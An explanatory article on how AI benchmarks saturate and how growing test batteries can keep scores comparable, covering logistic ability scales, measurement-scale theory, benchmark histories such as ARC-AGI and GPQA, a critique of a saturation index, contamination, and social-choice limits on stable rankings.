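# Open-ended and scale-free evaluation of AI: how a test can grow and stay comparable over time

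## What it means for a test to grow without losing its past

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench asks a system to fix real software bugs. Benchmarks supply much of the public record of how fast AI improves, but most stop distinguishing between the best systems within months or a few years, because those systems come to answer nearly everything correctly. Researchers then write a harder replacement, but nobody can compare its scores with scores on the original. In open-ended evaluation, researchers try to avoid this break by continuing to add harder material to a test while keeping old and new results comparable.

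An item is a single question or task. A battery is a set of items, or of whole tests, whose results evaluators combine into one score or ranking. The term "battery" comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. In *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, McPherson (2021) notes that a battery can measure only systems that solve at least one of its tasks but not all of them. A metric is the rule that turns answers into a score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that evaluators who confuse the metric with the quality it should measure can no longer ask whether the metric suits its purpose.

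The ceiling is the highest score a test allows. On a quiz it is 100%, or a little less if the answer key has mistakes. Where tasks have no single right answer, somebody has to choose the ceiling. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, gives each task a baseline b and a ceiling c, and converts a raw result r into (r − b)/(c − b), cut off at 0 and 1. Six of its ceilings are exact, such as solving every chess puzzle. Six are estimated engineering limits, four add a margin to the best known result, eight are based on a model of what is attainable or on a reference solution, and two are targets the authors set. Because of the cut-off, a system that beat an estimated ceiling would still score 100% on that task.

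A test is saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best systems and those systems score near its ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require both conditions in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. If the leading systems cluster at low scores, they call it stagnation, because a new kind of system may spread the scores out again. The distinction is hard to draw in practice, and the paper's own index uses the best score so far as a substitute for the ceiling.

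### A better system with a lower score

Suppose a test has 100 easy items and system A solves 95 of them, for a score of 95%. Later the test gains 100 hard items. A newer system, C, solves 98 of the easy items and 40 of the hard ones, for a score of 69% (138 out of 200). C is the better system, but its score is 26 points lower.

Nobody ran A on the hard items. It would have had to solve 44 of them to overtake C, which seems unlikely for a system that missed five easy ones, but we can't know without running it. Publishing the two halves of the test separately would remove the absurd comparison, but it would also produce two short records instead of what could have been one long one.

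The easy half connects the two systems because both took it. Shared results like these, through common items or common systems, form a link that lets evaluators put scores from two tests on one scale. The link here is weak. If the items behave like independent draws, C's three-point lead on the easy half has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a second run on similar items could easily reverse it. Nearly all the evidence that C is much stronger comes from the hard items, for which A has no results.

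### Why scores near the ceiling hide real differences

Most attempts to repair such a record rely on a formula called the logistic curve. It gives each system an ability and each item a difficulty, both as numbers on one line, and makes the chance of success depend on the gap between them:

chance of success = 1/(1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

The slope a sets how abruptly failure turns into success as ability rises. With a = 1 the curve gives these values:

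| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Expected failures per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 |
| 2 | 88% | 119 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 7 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 2 or 3 |

A system that climbs from a gap of 0 to a gap of 1 gains 23 percentage points, while the same climb from 5 to 6 adds less than half a point. Telling the first two levels apart with ordinary statistical confidence takes roughly 30 items. Telling the second two apart takes about 2,000, and even then a handful of errors in the answer key would hide the difference. Once a system scores 100%, further improvement no longer shows in the score, which gives only a lower bound on the system's ability. Claude Mythos Preview, a system that Anthropic described in an April 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a release), solved all 35 security challenges it attempted from the Cybench benchmark in every one of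 ten trials.

A test also fails to distinguish between systems when its items are too hard for all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that the early language systems GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. An item is informative about a system only when its difficulty roughly matches the system's ability. As systems improve, the easy items stop being informative first, so the test needs ever harder ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls this a "benchmark treadmill".

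Ho and colleagues apply the curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They give each benchmark one difficulty and one slope, and the curve predicts a system's score on it. A benchmark whose items vary widely in difficulty has a shallow slope and stays useful over a wider range of ability. For simplicity, they assume that one number can represent everything a system can do, though they say outright that this is false.

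The same formula gives the chance that one player beats another if the opponent's strength replaces the item's difficulty. Chess and other games use this model to rate players, and chess puzzles can be rated the same way.

### What kind of number a score is

How much a reader can conclude from a three-point difference depends on the kind of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the standard classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). It sorts scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without spoiling their use.

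An ordinal scale gives only an order. On the hardness scale for minerals, for example, a higher number means a harder mineral, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. On an interval scale, equal differences in number mean equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is a convention. In Celsius, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale adds a true zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one.

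*S. S. Stevens Revisited*, which reproduces a later version of the scheme, lists raw test scores as ordinal. On the logistic curve, a gain of a few points near 50% and the same gain near 99% represent very different gains in ability. Strictly, then, nobody should average percentages from different benchmarks. Stevens tolerated such averages because they had often led to fruitful results with ordinal numbers, and they go wrong only to the extent that the steps are unequal. Unequal steps cause trouble for a battery that grows upward, because old scores pile up where the steps are most compressed. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to the whole scheme as a guide to choosing statistics.

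Ability on the logistic curve can form an interval scale if the curve describes the results well. The predictions stay the same if we add a constant to every ability and difficulty, or multiply them all by a positive constant and divide the slopes by it, so researchers have to choose the zero and the unit. Ho and colleagues do this by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A ratio scale would need a meaningful zero. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) proposes a test with such a scale, which computes the difficulty of each item in bits and assigns abilities from zero to infinity.

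### Open-ended batteries and scale-free metrics

A battery is open-ended if it has no final set of items and can always take harder ones. AI researchers also use the term in other ways. Akhtar and colleagues apply it to questions that call for free text instead of multiple choice. Others speak of open-ended learning, in which a system keeps meeting new tasks indefinitely. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) found no commonly accepted measure for this kind of learning.

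"Scale-free" has no standard definition in AI evaluation. For long records, the relevant sense is a metric whose values do not depend on the range of difficulty the current items cover and which has no built-in maximum. A percentage meets neither condition. C's score fell from 98% to 69% because the items changed, and no system can score more than 100%.

An extension, meaning the addition of items, tests or systems to a battery already in use, therefore needs both properties, but having both does not guarantee a good measure. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a system makes no mistakes. The range is not fixed in advance, so systems cannot reach a maximum score, as they eventually will on a table of multiplications up to 99 × 99. But if a system has a horizon of 100 and a slight variant of it makes one mistake at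 size 10, the variant's horizon is only 9. There is also no reason to think that the step from 9 to 10 equals the step from 99 to 100.

Five conditions define more exactly what a growing battery has to preserve. Adding a new system should not reorder the existing ones (stability under new systems). Adding a duplicate of a test or system should not affect the ranking (stability under copies); otherwise anyone could change the ranking by entering the same algebra test twice.

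The next condition, agreement under pooling, requires that if two batteries both rank one system above another, the combined battery does too. Plain percentages can violate it. If A is tested on only five of the hard items and solves one, C leads on both the easy half, 98% to 95%, and the hard half, 40% to 20%. But pooling each system's answers gives A 96 right out of 105, or 91%, against 69% for C.

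With a common unit, a one-point difference means the same thing before and after the test is extended. The research institute Epoch AI aims for this with an index that combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so old systems' scores can shift a little.

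Finally, the battery needs headroom, meaning items that cover a range of difficulty above the best current system's ability. A metric without a maximum does not provide this by itself, because a score can only be as precise as the items behind it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best systems score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark appears, and considers one that starts at 80% already useless. The drawback is that a test on which every system scores close to zero provides little information about current systems. Mathematical proof can partly settle whether a metric can satisfy the other four conditions together.

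### The case for a continuous record, and the case for throwing tests away

The simplest reason to want such a record is that individual benchmarks are too short-lived to show a trend. By joining 38 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues could estimate that the best systems gained 0.55 units of ability a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They also extended the trend to October 2028, a forecast they describe as naive. A more urgent use is to detect acceleration, which should occur if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. In simulated data, Epoch AI could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

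Developers already use the idea in safety decisions. Some have policies that call for stronger precautions once a system reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to automate AI research. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch index and found that the recent slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the analysts placed the break. Anthropic still judged that the system did not cross its threshold, mainly because staff who used it daily did not find it close to replacing researchers. Anthropic also traced the gains it could identify to human work. The index alone could hardly have decided the question, because most of its benchmarks were too easy for the system and the error bars at the top were therefore wide. In July 2026, Anthropic still included the same trajectory in its assessment of Claude Opus 5.

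In an earlier case, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the most cautious answer available to the survey's key question was "<50% chance". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it considered the evidence inadequate to establish this and relied instead on its own test results and months of public use.

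Many researchers do not regard a saturated benchmark as a loss. Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, compares good benchmarks to the small tests that programmers write before the code exists. These tests fail at first, direct effort to what is missing, and eventually pass. Akhtar and colleagues partly agree. They consider saturation a success if the benchmark is valid and the systems have mastered the task, and a problem only when equal scores conceal unequal ability. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the old benchmark design obsolete and suggests dropping at least one of its features: a text-only format, short tasks, easy grading, and problems that human experts can solve.

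In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) move further from the standard test by having an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. The agent succeeded, at a cost of about $1,000 and with one avoidable human intervention. App stores can take that single success as a warning to expect automated submissions, without needing to place it on a scale. The researchers concede that such trials cannot cleanly rank systems, and that a trial repeated a year later is not comparable because the internet has changed. They also complain that with each new benchmark the field chases a new target without knowing whether ability is rising as fast as the scores, which is an argument for continuity between tests.

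People disagree largely because they want tests to answer different questions. A disposable test can show whether an AI system can publish an app. Finding out whether progress this year was twice as fast as last year requires a common unit that remains usable after any one set of items is replaced. But a long scale inherits the faults of the benchmarks used to build it, including developers' habit of training towards them.

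Safety thresholds fit neither case neatly. Whether a system has crossed one is a yes-or-no question, which suggests a disposable test, but a reassuring answer requires items that the newest system still fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post by a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

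## The record of benchmarks that filled up

When Yann LeCun and colleagues published MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in 1998, the best programs already misread fewer than 1% of the test images. Later benchmarks started out much harder, yet most filled up sooner. The table gives the first and later results for eight well-known benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Released | Early result | Later record |
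|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | read handwritten digits | 1998 | 0.7% to 12% errors | 0.23% errors in 2012 |
| ImageNet challenge | name the object in a photograph | 2010 | 28% errors | 2.3% errors in 2017, the contest's last year |
| GLUE | nine language tasks | April 2018 | about 70 points | above the human score of 87 by mid-2019 |
| SuperGLUE | eight harder language tasks | May 2019 | about 70 points | above the human score of 90 by January 2021 |
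| MMLU | multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | September 2020 | 44% | above 85% in 2023 |
| GPQA Diamond | the hardest part of GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | top five between 83% and 88% in late 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software bugs checked by programmers | August 2024 | 33% | about 81% in late 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions written by experts | January 2025 | under 10% | top five spread over 11 points in late 2025 |

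By early 2026, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* described MMLU as effectively solved. In May, Epoch AI said GPQA had "remarkable staying power" but was clearly saturated. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Humanity's Last Exam still separated the leading systems in late 2025.

Nobody recorded when most of these benchmarks stopped separating the best systems, so most of the dates in the last column mark something else. For GLUE and SuperGLUE, people usually quote the date on which a system passed the human score. Akhtar and colleagues object that systems can still differ measurably after that. On ImageNet, systems' error rates fell below the usual estimate for humans, about 5%, in 2015, and the contest continued to rank systems for two more years.

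The table also only loosely supports the common claim that benchmarks now last months where they once lasted years. GLUE filled up in about a year, while MMLU, which came later, took more than twice as long. How long a benchmark lasts depends on how hard it was at the start as well as on how fast AI improves.

### ARC-AGI and the software around the system

ARC-AGI is a benchmark series whose makers keep replacing the test. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to test learning new rules instead of recalling knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system must work out the rule that connects each pair and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5% of these puzzles in 2024. In December of that year, OpenAI's o3 reached 76%, or 88% with far more computing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, announced a second version in March 2025 and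 a third in March 2026.

ARC-AGI-2 filled up in less than two years. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24.03% on the hidden test set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winner scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85%. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of ARC-AGI for early 2027.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so players must work out the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, whereas the best AI systems scored under 1% in May 2026, according to Son in *ARC Prize benchmark reveals AI systems score under 1%*. By September one AI had scored 99.9%, but only in one of two test set-ups. They differ in their harness, the software that passes each game state to the AI and stores what it remembers. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the AI chooses to keep,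 while the other, a provider adapter, also preserves the AI's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| AI | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal. The benchmark is saturated when systems use provider adapters, but these three developers' systems still differ by more than 30 points on the standard harness. The harness also affects whether extra reasoning raises the score. GPT-6 Astra rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum on the standard harness, but with the adapter it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upward.

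Developers had already complained that the standard harness made their systems look weak. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning and condensing long histories tripled GPT-5.6's score. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by running it inside NVIDIA's own agent software. A low score can therefore come from the harness instead of the AI. Changing the harness breaks a long series of scores as badly as changing the items does, unless the evaluators run both versions side by side, as ARC Prize did.

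ARC Prize also counted moves, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Move counts could still distinguish systems after their percentage scores reach 100%.

### The first large survey

Eight famous benchmarks are a biased sample, since people remember the ones that mattered. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) did a much wider survey in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They collected results on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public repository, and tracked how the best score on each one changed over time.

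Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. The researchers then kept the 1,079 histories with at least five record scores spread over at least a year and used a clustering program to sort their curves by shape. The largest group, with 460 curves, grew steadily. A second group of 378 rose quickly and then flattened close to the highest reported value. The remaining 241 stayed flat for a long time before jumping suddenly.

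That last group shows the risk of retiring a benchmark as soon as its curve goes flat. Ott and colleagues list three possible reasons for a long halt: the benchmark may have reached its ceiling, the technology may be stuck, or researchers may have lost interest and stopped submitting results. The curve looks the same in all three cases. Ott and colleagues could not tell how far most benchmarks were from their ceilings because nobody had established those ceilings. To compare progress across benchmarks, they divided each gain by the difference between the first and the best reported score, which treats the best result so far as the end of the scale.

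The data were also incomplete. From a sample of papers, the researchers estimated that Papers With Code held only about a third of all record results, so some flat stretches in the scores may reflect missing results. The score histories end in 2021, before the release of GPQA, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam.

### Measuring saturation with an index

Akhtar and colleagues set out to measure saturation itself. They chose 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly ones that appeared in at least five reports from major developers between January 2022 and November 2025, and recorded the top five scores on each. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores, s₁ and s₅, with the gap that chance alone might produce on a test of n items:

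SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

index = exp(−R²)

R is small and the index is close to 1 when the top five are bunched together, and the index falls towards 0 as they spread apart. The researchers call 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high". Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

The textbook formula for this error divides by n, the number of items. The researchers divide by √n instead because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and dividing by n would have given the largest tests almost no error. Suppose a test has 10,000 items and the first and fifth systems score 92% and 90%. The default formula, with √n, is equivalent to using 100 items, so the error is 4 points and the index is 0.78, or "high". With all 10,000 items, the error is 0.4 points, the gap between the two scores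 is almost five times the error, and the index is practically zero.

The same happens with real benchmarks. Switching to the full number of items raises the index to the power √n, so anyone can recalculate the five examples for which the paper prints its figures:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index, default | Index, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
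| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

In the paper's sensitivity check across all 60 benchmarks, changing how the index was calculated altered the ranking only slightly but moved most benchmarks into a different one of five bins. With the full number of items, the ranking correlated at 0.92 with the default ranking (1 would mean an identical order), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same bin. When the researchers ignored test size, the correlation was 0.88 and 23.3% stayed. Using the top three systems instead of the top five gave a correlation of 0.92, with 48.3% staying. The researchers add that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring bin, though in the table above LiveCodeBench and MATH-500 each move three bins. The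 index can therefore support a statement that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but the claim that "nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated" depends on an exponent that the researchers chose as a compromise.

Using every item would not fully solve the problem either. Five systems of equal ability would still get slightly different scores by luck, and with the textbook error, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would typically push the index below 0.1. Real scores also vary for reasons other than the choice of items, such as the wording of the prompt. The square root is a rough allowance for noise that nobody has measured.

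That allowance is so large that it contradicts the paper's own reading of its results. The researchers count two scores as similar if they differ by less than 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% criterion. Their example of a benchmark that still separates the best systems well is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions. Its top five systems span 11 points, but that is only 1.23 of the researchers' standard errors, so by their criterion the five would be indistinguishable.

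The index also does not distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leaders are stuck at lower scores, because it measures only how closely their scores are bunched. LiveBench, which its makers refresh regularly to keep questions out of training data, has the highest index of the five at 0.99, yet its best systems scored only about 79%. MATH-500 has a lower index, although its best systems scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Part of the reason is that the formula allows for less random variation near 100%, so the same gap between scores lowers the index more there. Akhtar and colleagues do say that LiveBench looks stagnant, but a reader who relied on the index alone would retire it before MATH-500.

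### Age, size, secrecy and expert authors

The researchers used the index to study which benchmarks last, and their main finding was that older ones are more saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had an index of at least 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference is not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent factors in a regression that also included test size, popularity, format and other properties. The regression explains 88% of the variation in the index, but with so many predictors it could fit the 60 benchmarks closely and still predict new ones badly.

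Widely cited benchmarks had higher values, but once the researchers allowed for benchmark age, the correlation with citations dropped to 0.22, which is too weak to rule out chance in a sample this small.

The other consistent factor was size. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, and the paper recommends larger tests. This advice is sound, since more items make small differences visible. But the finding is partly circular, because the formula for the index includes the number of items. Doubling the size of a test lowers its index even if the five scores don't change.

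Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the data cannot show whether private tests last longer. The most quoted finding may still be that hiding the test questions does not help. Private benchmarks had about the same index values as public ones, and the paper recommends that benchmark makers not rely on secrecy alone. But even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold. With 29 of the 60 benchmarks saturated, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time. ARC-AGI-2 does show that a hidden test set can become saturated within two years.

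Benchmarks written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, which the paper's abstract presents as a main result. The result is weaker than it sounds because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the researchers say age still confounds the comparison. Also, one of their two named examples of lasting expert work is ARC-AGI, whose first version the top systems already seemed to have solved by early 2026, according to Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026* (2026).

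Age also explains most of the apparent advantage of multilingual benchmarks, which were 33 months old on average, compared with 49 months for English-only ones. The 31 benchmarks that ask for free text were about as saturated as the 28 that use multiple choice, and the two groups were similar in age. This is one of the firmer negative results because neither group is tiny.

The paper also recommends refreshing a test's questions regularly and points to Dynabench, which keeps collecting questions that fool current systems. But LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which both add new material over time, have high index values in the paper's own figures. Fresh questions of the same difficulty can keep answers from leaking, but they don't give scores more room to rise.

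### Why a benchmark stops separating systems

The most welcome cause is that systems have mastered the task, as they have with handwritten digits. A system that has mastered a task should do equally well on new items of the same kind.

Contamination produces the same high scores without the skill. It occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a system's training data. Akhtar and colleagues cite one demonstration in which training directly on a test set gave nearly perfect accuracy, and another in which GPT-4 and Claude could fill in missing parts of real test questions suspiciously well. They also cite Balloccu and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples.

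Hidden questions do not fully prevent contamination, because a system can learn the style of a test without seeing its items. ARC Prize (2025) noticed an AI using the benchmark's standard colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The winning entry in the 2025 contest relied heavily on synthetic training data, which the rules allow. Contamination is hard to separate from mastery here, since people also get good at puzzles by practising on similar ones.

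Faulty test items lower the score that a perfect system can get. Northcutt and colleagues later found 15 wrong labels among the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set. A system that read every digit correctly would be marked wrong on those 15, and the best system of 2012 was marked wrong on only 23. The problem is larger in MMLU, where Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of questions contain errors, so scores above roughly 93% may reflect the answer key more than knowledge. OpenAI found that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that systems often failed had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that scores increasingly reflected whether a system had seen the relevant code in training. The faulty tests hold scores down while exposure in training raises them, and the result can look like a steady plateau.

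A benchmark may also have too few items. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, although Akhtar and colleagues list it with 564. In late 2025, the first- and fifth-ranked systems were 4.8 points apart, and the textbook standard error of such a gap on 198 questions is about 3.6 points. Roughly 420 questions of the same kind would have been enough to distinguish them. GPQA was therefore limited partly by its size, and a longer test of the same difficulty would have kept distinguishing the top systems for somewhat longer.

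All four causes produce a cluster of similar scores at the top of a leaderboard, so a survey of leaderboards cannot show which one is responsible. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks are more saturated because years of exposure let developers tune their systems to them. But older benchmarks were also written to challenge weaker systems, so they would fill up first even if nobody had tuned a system to them. Benchmarks with documented faults were also more saturated, but they were about 20 months older on average, which gave critics more time to find the faults. The researchers acknowledge that their data do not identify the mechanism.

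Finding the cause requires changing the test and seeing what happens. Auditing the questions identifies faulty ones, and adding more of the same difficulty shows whether the test was too short. Writing new questions in the same way as the originals tests for contamination, because scores that depend on memorized answers should drop. When Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for a popular set of school mathematics problems, some systems lost several points and the leading ones lost hardly any.

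In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Systems scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set but kept almost the same order. If tuning to the old images had been the main cause, the systems that gained most from it should have fallen furthest, and they did not. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Scores on the two sets were therefore not directly comparable, even though the second was a careful copy of the first.

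## Theory of rankings when tests or systems are added

Every system scored lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but their order barely changed. The order is enough for many purposes, and it looks easier to preserve than the scores. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many rankings into one, addresses whether a ranking can stay the same as tests are added to a battery. The theory grew out of French work on elections in the 1780s.

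*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a battery of tests as an election. Each test is a voter, each system is a candidate, and each test's ranking of the systems is its ballot. The paper calls a benchmark ordinal if it combines only these rankings, and cardinal if it combines the scores themselves. Most popular ordinal benchmarks, including the HELM suite of language tests, rank systems by win rate, which is how often a system beats the others across all the tests.

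### Arrow's theorem and a tie-breaking newcomer

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no ordinal rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. In Zhang and Hardt's version, for batteries with at least three tests and three systems, the conditions are:

- Non-dictatorship: no single test settles the final order regardless of the others.
- Pareto efficiency: a system that beats another on every test also ranks above it overall.
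- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the final order of two systems depends only on how each test orders those two.
- Universality: the rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of test results.

Independence amounts to stability under new systems. If adding or removing other systems can never change the order of A and B, that order can depend only on A's and B's own results.

Zhang and Hardt show how win rates break this condition with an example of nine tests and three systems, which a fourth system then joins:

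| Number of tests | Order with three systems | Order with four systems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, system 1 beats system 2 on six tests and system 3 on four, for 10 wins. System 2 beats system 1 on three and system 3 on seven, also for 10 wins. System 3 beats system 1 on five and system 2 on two, for 7 wins. Zhang and Hardt divide each system's wins by the number of tests times the number of systems, which is 9 × 3 = 27. The win rates are therefore 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27, and systems 1 and 2 tie.

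System 4 loses to system 2 on all nine tests but to system 1 on only six. System 2 therefore rises to 19 wins and system 1 to 16, while system 3 beats the newcomer twice and reaches 9. The new win rates are 16/36, 19/36 and 9/36, so system 2 now leads, although no test has changed the order of the original three. (The preprint prints 17/36 for system 1. Nine tests with six pairs each must produce 54 wins, and 16 + 19 + 9 + 10 for the newcomer is exactly 54.)

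The newcomer finishes directly behind system 2 on every test, as a slightly weaker version of system 2 might. The developer of system 2 could therefore break the tie by submitting a second, worse system. The developer of system 1 could do the same and win 19 to 13. An exact duplicate of system 2 would instead put system 1 ahead, by 16 wins to 14.5 if a tie counts as half a win.

Win rates do resist manipulation by training on the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests a developer would have to train a system on to rank it first, assuming that such training makes it the best on those tests. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 systems, the median was 22 tasks under win rate and 13 under a plain average. In an average, a huge lead on one test can make up for many narrow losses, but a win rate ignores the size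 of the lead. The calculation keeps the set of competitors fixed, so it does not cover a developer who submits extra systems.

Replacing win rates with head-to-head majorities does not solve the problem in the nine-test example. System 1 beats system 2 on six tests to three, system 2 beats system 3 by seven to two, and system 3 beats system 1 by five to four. These majorities form a cycle, so they produce no ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and Arrow's theorem extends the problem to every ordinal rule.

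### How far real leaderboards can move

A theorem about all possible results does not tell us how often trouble occurs in practice. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured two properties of existing benchmarks. Diversity is the extent to which the tests disagree. With n tests and m systems, they add up each system's ranks across the tests and compute

diversity = 1 − 12S/(n²(m³ − m))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. The result is 0 if all tests give the same order and close to 1 if the orders are random. In the nine-test example the rank totals are 17, 17 and 20, so S is 6 and the diversity is 0.96.

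Sensitivity is the largest reordering that a supposedly irrelevant change can cause. For 11 ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the systems and searched the rest for the group whose inclusion would reorder these leaders most. On more than half of the benchmarks, some leader moved by at least half the length of the list of leaders. But seven of the 11 benchmarks cover only 26 systems, so the top fifth has about five members and half the list is two places. The search also looks for the worst case, and a typical new system would change the order less.

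For seven cardinal benchmarks, they used another disturbance, replacing some of each test's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the differences between systems on that test but should not change the systems' order. It is mathematically equivalent to giving the test less weight in the average, and the search could reduce a test's weight to a hundredth of another's or less. Reweighting could reverse the order of 54% of pairs of systems on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the most diverse of the seven (diversity 0.82), and 11% on GLUE (diversity 0.16).

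Diversity correlated with the share of reversed pairs at 0.96 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones. Zhang and Hardt conclude that a battery must trade diversity against stability. Part of this relationship is built in, because if all tests rank the systems in the same order, neither new weights nor new systems can change that order. The cardinal result concerns the choice of weights, and many people would not call a hundredfold change in weights trivial. It does not show that an average with fixed weights is unstable when systems are added.

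### Plain averages and the trouble with rescaling

A plain average of fixed scores is stable when systems are added, because each system's average depends only on its own results. Arrow's theorem does not apply, because an average uses the size of each lead as well as its direction. Averaging assumes that a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another, and whether that holds depends on the units of each test.

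Averages also satisfy agreement under pooling. Suppose A has a higher average than another system on a battery of 10 tests and on another battery of 30. Each system's average on the combined battery is a quarter of its first average plus three quarters of its second, so A must still lead. This works only if both systems took every test. In the earlier example of pooled percentages, A overtook C because A had skipped most of the hard items. Complete results are hard to get in a long record, since developers often withdraw old systems before anyone writes the new tests.

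Evaluators often rescale scores before averaging them so that tests with different units can count equally. If they base the rescaling on the current field, they lose stability under new systems. In this example, the worst score on each test becomes 0 and the best becomes 1:

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Plain average | Rescaled average before D joins | Rescaled average after D joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
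| A | 80 | 52 | 66 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 65 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0.38 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 10 | – | 0 |

System D scores far below the others on test 1, so adding it widens that test's range from 20 points to 80. A's ten-point lead over B on that test shrinks from half the range to an eighth, and B moves into first place. Adding a very strong system can have the same effect by raising the top of the range.

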